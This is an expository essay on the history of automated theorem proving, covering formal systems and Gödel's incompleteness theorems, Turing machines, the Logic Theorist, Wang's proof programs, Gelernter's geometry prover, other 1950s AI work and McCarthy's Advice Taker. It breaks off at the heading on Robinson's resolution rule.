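# Theorem proving as an approach to artificial intelligence, and why formal systems are a misleading model of computers

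## Formal systems, programs and Gödel's theorem

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science in which programs derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. In the 1950s it was one of the first approaches to artificial intelligence, and it came with a view of the computer itself as a device for producing theorems. This view raises the question of whether a computer, if it only follows fixed rules, can ever go beyond what a formal system (a set of axioms with mechanical rules of derivation) can prove.

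The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that formal systems leave some questions of arithmetic unsettled. In *Gödel's Proof* (1958), a short book for non-specialists, Nagel and Newman concluded that computers must reason less flexibly than people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter replied in 2001 that nothing in a computer's design ties what it prints to mathematical truth. Judging between these views requires a few terms from logic and one exact result about programs.

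### Strings, rules and readings

The axiomatic method, which goes back to Greek geometry, is to accept a few statements without proof and derive everything else from them by logic. According to Nagel and Newman, most students believed for about two thousand years that Euclid's axioms were true of space, and therefore that the theorems were too. In the nineteenth century mathematicians showed that Euclid's axiom about parallel lines does not follow from his other axioms, and they built geometries on axioms that contradict it. After that, they had to ask separately whether a statement follows from the axioms and whether the axioms are true of anything. In David Hilbert's 1899 axioms for geometry, "point" and "line" had only the meaning that the axioms gave them, so a derivation that is valid for points and lines stays valid if the words stand for something else.

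A formal system makes this separation complete. It consists of a fixed set of symbols, some starting strings (the axioms) and rules for deriving new strings from old ones. Any string derived this way is a theorem of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the key condition that a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a given string is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A mechanical procedure can therefore also check any supposed proof line by line. Gödel made the same point in a 1933 passage quoted in *On mind & Turing's machines* (Sieg, 2006). He wrote that the rules of inference "refer only to the outward structure of the formulas, not to their meaning", so a person who knew no mathematics, or a machine, could apply them.

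Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) contains a system small enough to take in whole. The pq-system has three symbols: the letters p and q and the hyphen. Its axioms are all the strings of the form `xp-qx-`, where x stands for a row of hyphens, the same row in both places. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but anyone who can compare two rows of hyphens can recognise one. There is a single rule. Given a theorem of the form `xpyqz`, where x, y and z are rows of hyphens, one may derive `xpy-qz-`, which has one more hyphen in the second row and one more in the third. Here is a derivation:

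1. `--p-q---` is an axiom, with two hyphens for x.
2. `--p--q----` follows from line 1 by the rule.
3. `--p---q-----` follows from line 2 by the rule.

The strings are not about numbers until we give them an interpretation, which is a way of reading them as statements about something. Under the obvious interpretation, a row of hyphens stands for the number of hyphens in it, p means "plus" and q means "equals". The three lines then read 2 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. Logicians call a system sound if it proves only statements that are true under the intended interpretation. The pq-system is sound under this one, because each axiom gives the correct result of adding 1 to a number and the rule adds 1 to both sides of an equation. The system can also prove every true sum of two positive whole numbers, by starting from the right axiom and applying the rule enough times.

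The strings allow other readings. If p means "equals" and q means "taken from", the last line reads "2 equals 3 taken from 5", which is also true. If p meant "times", the same line would be false.

Hofstadter then adds a second kind of axiom, all strings of the form `xp-qx`. With a single hyphen for x this gives `-p-q-`, which under the first interpretation reads 1 + 1 = 1. The old rule now yields `-p--q--`, or 1 + 2 = 2, and infinitely many other errors. Each step is as mechanical as before, so a machine that lists the theorems of the enlarged system can run without fault and still print falsehoods. Reading q as "is greater than or equal to" restores soundness without changing the rules. Then 1 + 1 ≥ 1 is true, and so is every other theorem, although some truths, such as 2 + 2 ≥ 1, are not theorems. Soundness therefore depends on the interpretation as well as on the rules.

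The remaining two terms involve negation, for which the pq-system has no symbol. Suppose we extend Hofstadter's example with a letter n, which means "it is not the case that" when placed at the front of a string. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement of its language. With the original axioms and rule, no string that begins with n is derivable, so the system is consistent. It is also incomplete, since neither `-p-q-` nor `n-p-q-` is a theorem. Adding as axioms all the strings `nxpyqz` in which the length of z differs from the combined length of x and y makes the system complete, consistent and sound. Adding Hofstadter's second kind of axiom as well makes it inconsistent, because both `-p-q-` and `n-p-q-` are then theorems.

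Consistency is a weaker property than soundness. For example, the enlarged system without the axioms for n never contradicts itself, but it proves that 1 + 1 = 1. An inconsistent system with the ordinary rules of logic is useless, because under those rules every statement follows from a contradiction.

Deriving theorems one by one cannot show that a system is consistent, because the next theorem might always contradict an earlier one. One way to prove consistency is to find a model, an interpretation under which all the axioms are true, since true statements cannot contradict each other. Nagel and Newman give an example with five axioms about two unspecified classes, K and L. One axiom requires that any two members of K belong to exactly one member of L, and another that no member of L contain more than two members of K. If K is the three corners of a triangle and L is its three sides, we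 can check by inspection that all five axioms are true. Nobody can inspect the whole numbers in this way, because there are infinitely many of them. Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of arithmetic by reasoning about the system's strings instead.

### What Gödel proved

By the early twentieth century many mathematicians assumed that every field of mathematics could have a set of axioms sufficient to prove all its truths. Gödel refuted this assumption for arithmetic. By the modern form of his first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language includes statements the system can neither prove nor disprove.

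The theorem needs each of its conditions. If the axioms did not have to be mechanically recognisable, one could declare every true statement of arithmetic an axiom. The result would be consistent and complete, but no program could list its axioms. (Some textbooks ask only that a program can list the axioms, which is equivalent because any theory with listable axioms also has a set of axioms that a program can recognise.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the minimum for "enough arithmetic" at Robinson arithmetic, a system of seven axioms about zero, the step from a number to the next, addition and multiplication. The theorem can fail for weaker systems. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of addition alone is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for elementary Euclidean geometry. An inconsistent system with ordinary logic proves every statement, so it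 is trivially complete. Gödel's own proof needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

The proof begins by turning strings into numbers, as the pq-system can illustrate. Write 1 for a hyphen, 2 for p and 3 for q. The string `--p-q---` becomes 11213111, and adding a hyphen to the end of a string means multiplying its number by ten and adding one. A whole derivation can also be coded as one number, with a 0 between lines. The three-line derivation of 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 11213111011211311110112111311111. A routine arithmetic calculation can then determine whether one number codes a proof of the string that another number codes.

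Let F be any consistent system with enough arithmetic. Checking whether a number encodes a proof of a given formula is a routine calculation, so the language of F contains a formula Proof(x, y) that represents it. F proves Proof(x, y) whenever x is the number of a proof in F of formula number y, and disproves it for every other pair of numbers. Define Provable(y) as "there is a number x such that Proof(x, y)". Provable(y) is harder to deal with because a search for a suitable x may go on forever. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing a test for proofs with a test for theorems, which systems of this power usually lack.

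Gödel next needed a formula about its own number. For any formula with one variable and number n, let d(n) be the number of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable with n. Since d is computable, F can express it. Let b be the number of the formula "not Provable(d(x))". Replacing x with b gives the sentence "not Provable(d(b))", which is called G, the Gödel sentence of F. By the definition of d, d(b) is the number of G itself. F therefore proves that G is equivalent to the statement that F has no proof of G.

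Suppose F proved G. The proof would have a number, and F could verify it, so F would prove that G is provable. But F would also derive from G that G is not provable, which would make F inconsistent. If F is consistent, then it has no proof of G. In that case G is true, because as a statement of arithmetic it amounts to the claim that no number codes a proof of G.

If F disproved G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each individual number that that number does not. This is not strictly a contradiction, and Gödel used his stronger assumption to rule it out. Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

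The construction of G guarantees only that G and the statement of its unprovability are true or false together, not that they mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about describing G, as people often do, as a sentence that says it has no proof. Provability is also always relative to a system. The encyclopedia makes this point to correct a more common mistake, the belief that Gödel found truths that nobody can ever prove. Anyone can add G to F as an axiom, and the larger system proves G in one line. That system has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove, and so on without end.

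The second incompleteness theorem concerns Hilbert's hope for a proof of consistency. F can express its own consistency as the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. The argument above, that G has no proof if F is consistent, is elementary enough to formalize in F, although this takes slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem. F therefore proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. A different system may still prove it. Standard set theory, for instance, proves that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, though this will reassure only those who already trust set theory.

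### Turing's machines

These theorems depend on the word "mechanical", which no one had defined exactly in 1931. Gödel had proved his result for one large system, a variant of the *Principia Mathematica* of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and for certain extensions of it. It was unclear how widely the result applied beyond these systems.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied the definition. He started from a person who works out a number with pencil and paper, and pared the activity down. His machine has a tape, which consists of squares, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of states (Turing's term was "m-configurations"). The state and the scanned symbol together determine what happens next. The machine may print or erase a symbol,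 move one square to the left or right, and change its state. A finite table lists what it does in each case, and that table is what people now call a program. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, on every other square:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | print 0, move right | q2 |
| q2 | blank | move right | q3 |
| q3 | blank | print 1, move right | q4 |
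| q4 | blank | move right | q1 |

Turing then assigned numbers to machines, as Gödel had to formulas. He wrote each line of the table in a standard code of letters and replaced the letters with digits, so that this machine became the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Because a machine's description is a string of symbols, another machine can read it from its tape. Turing designed a universal machine that reads the description of any machine in this way and computes whatever that machine would compute. An ordinary computer does the same when it loads a program.

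Alonzo Church and Gödel proposed definitions of computability that looked quite different but turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. Gödel thought Turing's was the most convincing. In 1964, as Sieg reports, he credited it with providing "a precise and unquestionably adequate definition of the general concept of formal system". With that definition, the incompleteness theorems apply to every system whose rules a machine can follow, whatever its symbols look like.

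Turing used his machines mainly to show that there are questions no machine can settle. A simpler version of his argument starts by assuming that a machine T can tell, for any machine and any starting tape, whether that machine will ever print a 0. We could then build a machine H that takes a machine's description and uses T to find out whether that machine will print a 0 when its tape holds its own description. H stops without printing a 0 if T outputs yes, and prints a 0 if T outputs no. When H is given its own description, it prints a 0 if and only if it does not print a 0. This is impossible, so T cannot exist.

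Turing derived from this that no mechanical method can decide which formulas of standard logic are provable. A machine can, however, list them. Gödel asked his students in lectures in 1939 to imagine a machine with a crank that writes down one logically valid formula at each turn and, given enough turns, writes down every one. He called it "a thinking machine in the literal sense", at least for the job of deriving such formulas. For the simplest part of logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "not", he also described a typewriter that rings a bell whenever someone types a valid formula. No such typewriter is possible for full logic, which adds "all" and "some". The crank machine is still possible there, but a person waiting for a particular formula may never learn whether it will appear.

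The difference between listing and deciding gives a second way to prove Gödel's first theorem. If a sound formal system could prove, for every machine, either that it will eventually print a 0 or that it never will, we could settle the question for any machine by listing the theorems until one of the two statements appeared. That procedure would be a T, and no T exists. Every sound system therefore leaves some statements of this kind undecided, and all such statements can be translated into arithmetic.

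### What programs and formal systems have in common

The relation between programs and formal systems is exact, and it runs in both directions.

For any formal system there is a program that lists its theorems. The program goes through all finite sequences of strings in order of length and checks whether every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. When the check succeeds, it prints the last line. This is far too slow to be practical, but every theorem eventually appears because each has a proof of finite length. The rules of a formal system determine which steps are allowed but not which to take, and at most points in a proof many are allowed, so the program must have its own way of handling the choice. Turing noticed this gap. He distinguished his automatic machines from "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice,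 and remarked that choice machines were the kind one would use for axiomatic systems. The listing program needs no operator because it tries every choice in turn.

Conversely, the strings that any program prints are the theorems of some formal system. A snapshot of the machine, consisting of the tape's contents, the scanned square and the state, can be written as a string. The first snapshot is the axiom. One rule, taken from the machine's table, derives each snapshot from the one before, and another extracts the printed string from a snapshot. Logicians either write the snapshots in separate symbols and do not count them as theorems, or rebuild the system so that it does not need them. For a program that takes input, each string can record both the input and the output.

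Turing's first machine is simple enough to be described as a formal system without snapshots. The axiom is 0. If a theorem ends in 0, one may write a 1 after it; if it ends in 1, one may write a 0. The theorems are therefore 0, 01, 010, 0101 and so on, which match the successive stages of the machine's output, leaving out the blank squares. This system fully meets the definition of a formal system. But no one has given 0101 an interpretation, so it is not a statement about anything and is neither true nor false.

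In this sense, a computer is confined to what some formal system can prove, but this restricts it very little. Every program has a corresponding formal system, whose theorems need not be true or even be statements. A program that prints bus timetables has such a system, and so does one that prints 1 + 1 = 1. If a program prints a sentence today and its negation tomorrow, the corresponding system is inconsistent. It still need not prove everything, because its rules describe the program's steps and may include none of the ordinary rules of logic.

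Gödel's first theorem does rule out a program that prints every true statement of arithmetic and no false ones. To apply the theorem to a particular computer, one would first have to choose a way to read its output as statements of arithmetic, and then show that these statements are the theorems of a consistent system that contains enough arithmetic. Knowing that the computer follows fixed rules does not settle how to read its output or show that the resulting statements are the theorems of such a system.

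## The first theorem-proving programs, 1955 to 1960

Listing every theorem of a formal system is far too slow, and the system's rules don't specify which step to take next in a proof. The programmers who tried to make computers prove theorems in the 1950s therefore worked mainly on how to choose the steps.

Researchers began with logic for practical reasons. *Principia Mathematica* set out a whole system of axioms, rules and hundreds of theorems, each proved from what came before. A programmer could copy the system into a computer without giving the machine any knowledge of the world, and anyone could check the output. Finding a proof also looked like thinking, because students of logic know the rules long before they are good at finding proofs, whereas someone who knows the rules of multiplication can already multiply.

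In 1954 the logician Martin Davis wrote the first theorem-proving program, which ran on a computer in Princeton and used Presburger's method for deciding the truth of any statement about addition. By Davis's own later account, the program's best result was a proof that two even numbers always add up to an even number. He did not publish the results at the time. O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, counts two later projects as the first major published work in the field: the Logic Theorist, from about 1956, and a set of programs that the logician Hao Wang wrote in 1958. Both proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, but their methods were so different that they started a lasting argument.

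### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, studied how people make decisions with limited time and information. Newell had been a student of the mathematician George Pólya, who wrote about heuristics, rules of thumb that often help guide a search without guaranteeing a solution. Newell and Simon worked out the Logic Theorist at the end of 1955, and it ran on RAND's computer, JOHNNIAC, in 1956.

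The program dealt with the simplest part of logic, without "all" and "some", in which letters such as p and q stand for whole statements. In *Principia*, "p implies q" is defined as "not-p or q". The system has five axioms for this part of logic, and the Logic Theorist could use these rules:

- Substitution: put any expression in place of a letter, everywhere the letter occurs.
- Replacement: exchange a connective for its definition, or the reverse.
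- Detachment: from A and "A implies B", derive B.
- Chaining: from "a implies b" and "b implies c", derive "a implies c".

Theorem 2.01 of *Principia* is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". In other words, a statement that implies its own negation is false. The proof is short:

1. (p or p) implies p. This is an axiom, number 1.2.
2. (not-p or not-p) implies not-p. This comes from line 1 by substituting not-p for p.
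3. (p implies not-p) implies not-p. This comes from line 2 by the definition of "implies".

Each line is easy to check, but the rules give no reason to put not-p into that particular axiom rather than any of infinitely many other expressions. The Logic Theorist avoided trying them all by starting from the theorem it had to prove. It first computed a rough description of the theorem, by counting such things as distinct letters and the places they fill, and looked for an axiom or earlier theorem with the same description. Theorem 2.01 and axiom 1.2 match because each has one distinct letter, which occurs twice to the left of the main "implies" and once to the right. The program then tried to make the two expressions identical. On the right, the theorem has not-p where the axiom has p, so the substitution has to be not-p for p. On the left, the theorem has "implies" where the axiom has "or",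 and the definition turns one into the other.

When substitution alone did not work, the program looked for a different statement that would be enough to prove the goal. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes its search for a proof of "p implies p". No stored theorem was similar enough for substitution, so the program tried detachment in reverse. It looked for theorems of the form "A implies (p implies p)", since a proof of A would then prove the goal. It found one by putting not-p for q in "p implies (q or p)" and applying the definition of "implies", which gave "p implies (p implies p)". The program then had to prove p, which was impossible because p stands for any statement.

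Chaining succeeded because the program already had the theorem "p implies (p or p)" and only needed "(p or p) implies p", which is axiom 1.2. Here it worked forward from the left-hand side of the goal, but it could also work backward from the right-hand side. If it had "b implies c", it could prove "a implies c" by proving "a implies b". The program kept a list of all such subproblems and applied the same methods to each, which produced further subproblems. It could try the simpler-looking ones first.

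The team compared this with going through all possible proofs in order of length, which they named the British Museum algorithm, after the joke about monkeys at typewriters who eventually reproduce all the books in the museum. Its problem is combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a search goes deeper. If the rules allowed ten different steps at every point, there would be 100 million sequences of eight steps and a trillion sequences of twelve. At one operation per sequence, JOHNNIAC, which performed about 15,000 operations a second, would need almost two hours for the sequences of eight steps and about two years for those of twelve. Newell and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search would take hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs of theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

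For the main experiment they gave the program the first 52 theorems of Chapter 2 of *Principia* in order, and let it use the theorems it had already proved. It proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose steeply with the number of steps in the proof. Most of the 14 failures came from running out of time or memory, though the team knew of one theorem that the program could never have proved.

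The program's success depended heavily on which theorems it already had in memory. It proved theorem 2.12 ("p implies not-not-p") in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems, but found no proof when it had only the axioms. When the experimenters added one earlier theorem to the axioms as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. Extra theorems sometimes slowed the program down. It took about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with every earlier theorem in memory, because it explored so many useless paths, but only about 15 minutes with the axioms and one well-chosen theorem.

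### Wang's systematic method

Wang spent the summer of 1958 at IBM's research laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, where he wrote three programs for the IBM 704 computer. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) gives their method in full.

It avoids detachment, the main source of guesswork in *Principia*'s system. Deriving q by detachment requires finding a p such that both p and "p implies q" are theorems, and there is no limit to how complicated p might be. In the 1930s Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had found ways to do logic without detachment, in which no line of a proof is more complex than its conclusion. A program using such a method can search only the parts of the statement it is trying to prove.

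Each line in Wang's system has an arrow with a list of formulas on either side, and either list may be empty. The line is correct if, whatever the letters stand for, at least one formula on the left is false or at least one on the right is true. The program takes the first connective it comes to and removes it, by a fixed rule for each connective on each side of the arrow. Theorem 2.01 goes as follows:

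1. `P implies not-P → not-P` is the theorem, with its main "implies" turned into an arrow. An implication is true when its second part is true or its first part is false, so the program has to check both cases.
2. `not-P → not-P` is the case in which the second part is true. A formula loses its "not" when it crosses the arrow, so this becomes `→ not-P, P` and then `P → P`.
3. `→ not-P, P` is the case in which the first part is false. It also becomes `P → P`.

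A line with no connectives left is correct exactly when some letter appears on both sides, as P does here. If a final line fails this test, it supplies a counterexample. For instance, the program reduces "P implies Q" to `P → Q`, which is wrong when P is true and Q is false. Every step removes a connective, so the procedure always ends, with either a proof or a disproof.

Wang counted *Principia*'s axioms and definitions as theorems to prove, which made about 220 in the first five chapters. The program proved them all in about 37 minutes. Reading cards and printing took up most of that, and the computing itself took less than three minutes. He set his results beside those of the Logic Theorist:

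| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| The 52 theorems | 38 proved | all proved in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | proved in 12 minutes | proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | no proof after 23 minutes | proved in about 6 seconds |

The 704 was a faster computer than JOHNNIAC, but nowhere near 240 times faster, which is the difference on theorem 2.45.

The choice of problems helped Wang's program too. Removing a connective can split one line into two, so the proof of a formula with k connectives may need as many as 2^(k+1) − 1 lines. One formula that Wang tried has 13 occurrences of "if and only if" and a complete proof of about 16,000 lines. The machine took almost half an hour to settle it without printing the proof, and he estimated that printing would bring the time to about five hours. The longest theorem of this kind in *Principia* has only 36 symbols,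 so this growth in proof length is hardly noticeable there.

Another program dealt with the logic of "all" and "some". Turing had shown that no machine can decide every question in this logic, but Wang was surprised to find that all 158 theorems on *Principia*'s list belong to a simple part of it that a machine can decide. The program proved 139 of them in about an hour, and by November 1959 an improved version proved all 158 in about four minutes. Wang suspected a bug when the printed proof of theorem 13.3 did not use the logic of "all" and "some", which Whitehead and Russell had used to prove it. He checked and found that the theorem can be proved without it.

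He was just as relaxed about Gödel's theorem. Nobody, he wrote, had found an ordinary theorem of number theory that the current axioms could not prove, so incompleteness was no obstacle to a machine that was meant to prove ordinary theorems. (Logicians have since found some fairly natural statements about whole numbers that the usual axioms of arithmetic leave open, but they are rare.)

The remaining program came closest to the popular picture of a computer turning out theorems. Wang had it form propositions from basic symbols, test them and keep those that were true and not trivial. It went through about 14,000 propositions an hour and kept about 1,000. After a few hours it had produced so many theorems that he did not try to analyse them. His tests for triviality were too crude, and he had no good mechanical test for interest. He suggested that a "deep" theorem might be a short formula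 with only long proofs, but thought such criteria would be hard to find before doing the mathematics.

### Proving theorems or imitating people

Wang thought his results exposed a basic weakness in the rival approach of Newell, Shaw and Simon. In his view, they had brought elaborate methods to an easy problem, like someone who takes a butcher's knife to a chicken, and had "failed even to kill the chicken". Their case for heuristics depended on a comparison with the British Museum algorithm, which he called a particularly inefficient choice. They had set aside better-known procedures, such as truth tables, because they held that these do not yield proofs in Whitehead and Russell's sense. But Wang's program did print proofs, and he saw no reason to consider them less acceptable.

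He also preferred the word "strategy" to "heuristic". He complained that people used "heuristic" for the art of discovery but often meant only a method that might not work. Strategies could help his own method, since a person can often see which case will complete a proof without going through all the earlier ones. But he wanted to put off questions of strategy until they mattered, in number theory or in the full logic of "all" and "some", where no efficient general method existed. Later programmers used a single general rule, called resolution, to prove theorems in that logic.

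The standard reply to Wang is that the Logic Theorist was never meant to be fast. *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon's report of 1956, already said that the program relied on methods like those psychologists had observed in people. By 1958 Newell and colleagues were presenting it as a theory of human problem solving. They thought a brain and a computer could share a program, but did not claim that a computer's circuits resemble a brain. As evidence they pointed out that the Logic Theorist does better when problems come in a helpful order, responds to hints, breaks problems into subproblems and exhausts one approach before trying another.

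This reply answers only part of Wang's criticism. The order of the problems affects people but not Wang's program, which proves each theorem from scratch, so on that point the Logic Theorist is the better model of a human being. But Newell and colleagues had relied mostly on the fact that their program worked at all. They argued that no other fully specified program could solve such problems except by exhaustive searches that would take centuries. Wang wrote a counterexample that same summer, so success at proving theorems could no longer count as strong evidence that a program works the way people do. The remaining evidence was thin, and the team acknowledged that they had not yet compared the program in detail with people solving the same problems.

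Researchers came to pursue the two aims separately. In 1995 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie divided the history of computer proof into work that simulates human deduction, work that treats any likeness to people as irrelevant, and work in which a person guides the machine. He found that the researchers who simulated human deduction were committed to artificial intelligence, while those who ignored human methods were mostly logicians. According to the historian Stephanie Dick, the disagreement was about more than method. In *After Math* (2017), a lecture on computer proof in the postwar United States, she describes several communities with different visions of the field, whose members "reimagined what 'reasoning' itself might be".

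Dick has also questioned how human the Logic Theorist was. Her 2015 essay describes the work of getting it to run on JOHNNIAC, which had a fast memory of only 4,096 words. The programmers had to invent ways of storing and linking lists of symbols that suited the machine and had no counterpart in the way people do logic. Daston (2015), in *Simon and the Sirens*, discusses this essay as part of the history of bounded rationality, Simon's name for reasonable choice under limits of time, knowledge and computing power. Computers also have limits, but different ones from people, and some of the program's structure came from JOHNNIAC's limits.

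### Gelernter's geometry program

Herbert Gelernter, a physicist at IBM, developed a program that proved theorems in school geometry. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backward from the goal, but it also used a diagram. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had suggested the diagram in 1956.

For example, a diagram can help prove that a point on the bisector of an angle is equally far from both sides. Let B be the corner of the angle and D a point on the bisector, and let A and C be the points where perpendiculars from D meet the two sides. The goal is to prove that AD and CD are equal, which would follow if they were matching sides of two congruent triangles. AD is a side of triangles ABD and ACD, and CD is a side of CBD and ACD, so there are several pairs to try. Now put B at (0, 0), D at (5, 0), A at (3.2, 2.4) and C at (3.2, −2.4). ABD and CBD then both have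 sides of 3, 4 and 5, while ACD has sides of 3, 3 and 4.8. A program can therefore rule out the pairs that match ACD with either of the others after a little arithmetic. ABD and CBD pass the test, and they are congruent because they have right angles at A and C, equal angles at B and the side BD in common.

The test is logically sound because the diagram is a model of the theorem's premises, and whatever follows from the premises is true in the diagram. A subgoal that is false in the diagram therefore can't be proved from those premises, and the program can safely drop it unless rounding errors in the measurements made it look false. A subgoal that passes the test still needs a proof, since a triangle may look isosceles only because someone happened to draw it that way. Several subgoals may also pass. In the example, the congruence of ACD with its own mirror image is also true in the diagram.

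In early spring 1959 the program, some 20,000 instructions long, proved its first theorem on an IBM 704. It later solved many problems from high-school textbooks and final examinations. Gelernter's group thought the average student would find some of them quite difficult.

People who solve geometry problems look at the figure in a similar way and do not try to prove what is plainly false, but the diagram in Gelernter's program was just a list of coordinates that the experimenters had typed in. The program also took some facts from the diagram without proof, such as which side of a line a point lies on, so it depended on a properly drawn figure. *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving* (Reiter, 1972) showed that the program's whole way of working, including its use of the diagram, could be written down as a formal system and extended to subjects other than geometry. A formal approach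 can therefore take account of what the symbols stand for, and Gelernter's program worked as well as it did because it checked its strings against an interpretation of them.

### What else artificial intelligence tried in the 1950s

The Logic Theorist is the obvious example of early artificial intelligence proving theorems, but Hofstadter's 2001 remark that the field did "nothing but churn out proofs" does not describe it very well. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) gives the aim as learning how it is possible to solve difficult problems, and names playing chess, discovering scientific laws and understanding English prose alongside proving theorems. The program's creators had no use for the proofs, which had been in print for more than forty years. They were interested in the search, including the failures, and had the program print its abandoned subproblems so that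 they could compare them with the remarks of people thinking aloud. Their next major program, the General Problem Solver, applied one method to both logic and puzzles. It found a difference between the present situation and the goal, then looked for an action that would reduce it.

Much of the field did not involve proofs. John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal's seven topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and creativity, but not theorem proving. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a computer translating some sixty Russian sentences into English, with a vocabulary of 250 words. Alex Bernstein's 1957 chess program, also developed at IBM, considered seven plausible moves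 at each turn and looked two moves ahead for each player.

Other programs learned, including a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. It scored positions by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It looked several moves ahead, compared the score it reached with the score it had given the original position, and adjusted the weights to bring the two scores closer together. Samuel reported in 1959 that a program of this kind could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it. His program had no axioms specifying which positions were good, and its scores were estimates that could be wrong.

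Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, a design for recognising patterns such as letters or Morse code, used many small units working at the same time. Some units detected simple features, others each added up the evidence for one letter, and the system chose the letter with the most evidence. It could improve by changing how much each feature counted. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, learned to classify patterns by changing the strengths of its connections. Both men presented their work at a symposium near London in November 1958, months after Wang's summer at IBM.

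Hofstadter's remark is therefore wrong about the field as a whole. It is partly true of what people noticed, because proofs were the early result that most resembled serious intellectual work, and many researchers went on to treat logic as the natural language for a thinking machine. But computers could already do more than derive theorems in the 1950s, when Samuel's program ran on the same model of computer that Wang and Gelernter used for their proofs.

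### The ten-year forecast

Simon predicted in a November 1957 lecture, which he and Newell published the next year, that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, that one would write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He said there were already machines that think, learn and create.

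The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that it was "irresponsible" to use such words about machines without saying carefully what they meant. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon and Newell's answer, which was that they meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". This did little to meet the objection. Their evidence in 1957 was a program that could prove about three-quarters of a list of elementary theorems, all of which people had already proved. No program found a new and important theorem within the ten years. That is a harder task, because the proofs are much longer, nobody knows beforehand that a proof exists, and someone or something has to recognise that the theorem is worth proving. Wang's theorem generator failed completely at recognising which theorems were worth proving.

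Wang also expected machines to prove difficult new theorems before very long, though he set no date. He thought they would help mathematicians sooner by filling in the gaps in a proof that a person had outlined and checking every step, much as a programmer debugs a program. By the time he lectured on his work in the summer of 1960, an IBM computer called Stretch had gone through 376 theorems of *Principia* in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours coding them. In The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, he called progress so far "slight", though better than he had expected.

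## Logic as a general method for reasoning, 1958 to 1987

Programs in the 1950s proved theorems in logic and geometry. John McCarthy, one of the four proposers of the Dartmouth workshop, thought the same kind of deduction could guide a machine's everyday behaviour. He presented the idea in 1958, at the symposium near London where Selfridge and Rosenblatt described their pattern recognisers. A large share of artificial intelligence researchers spent much of the next thirty years trying to make it work.

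### The Advice Taker

McCarthy (1960) proposed a program called the Advice Taker in *Programs with Common Sense*. It would store what it knew as sentences in a logical language and deduce further sentences from them. If a deduced sentence was a command, the program would carry it out. People could improve its behaviour just by telling it things, without knowing how it worked inside.

In McCarthy's example, he is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. Put into English, the main premises are:

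- I am at my desk. The desk and the car are at home. Home and the airport are in the county.
- If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
- I can walk between any two places at home. Once I am in the car, I can drive from where it stands to anywhere in the county.
- I want to be at the airport.
- If a series of actions would achieve something I want, I should do the first of them.

The desk and the car are both at home, so I can walk from the desk to the car. Home and the airport are both in the county, so I can then drive to the airport. Walking and then driving would achieve what I want, so the program deduces `do(go(desk, car, walking))`. This string is a theorem of the system, although as a command it is neither true nor false.

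The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, suggested that McCarthy should have sent his paper to a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He doubted that the conclusion followed from the premises in any serious sense, since a taxi might be cheaper, the traveller might do better to cancel the flight, and the premises did not mention the time. He objected mainly that a machine with human knowledge would have millions of facts in memory, and he did not believe that any program could pick out the ones relevant to a given problem.

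McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about reasoning, not as a practical travel problem. He also explained why he had not given the program the fact that one can drive from home to the airport. A county with 1,000 known places has almost 500,000 pairs of places, and nobody remembers a separate fact about each pair, so people must work such things out when they need them. He agreed that a practical system would have to be far more complex. But he thought, too optimistically as it turned out, that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties and that more complexity would be easy to add once someone had solved them.

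### Robinson's resolution rule

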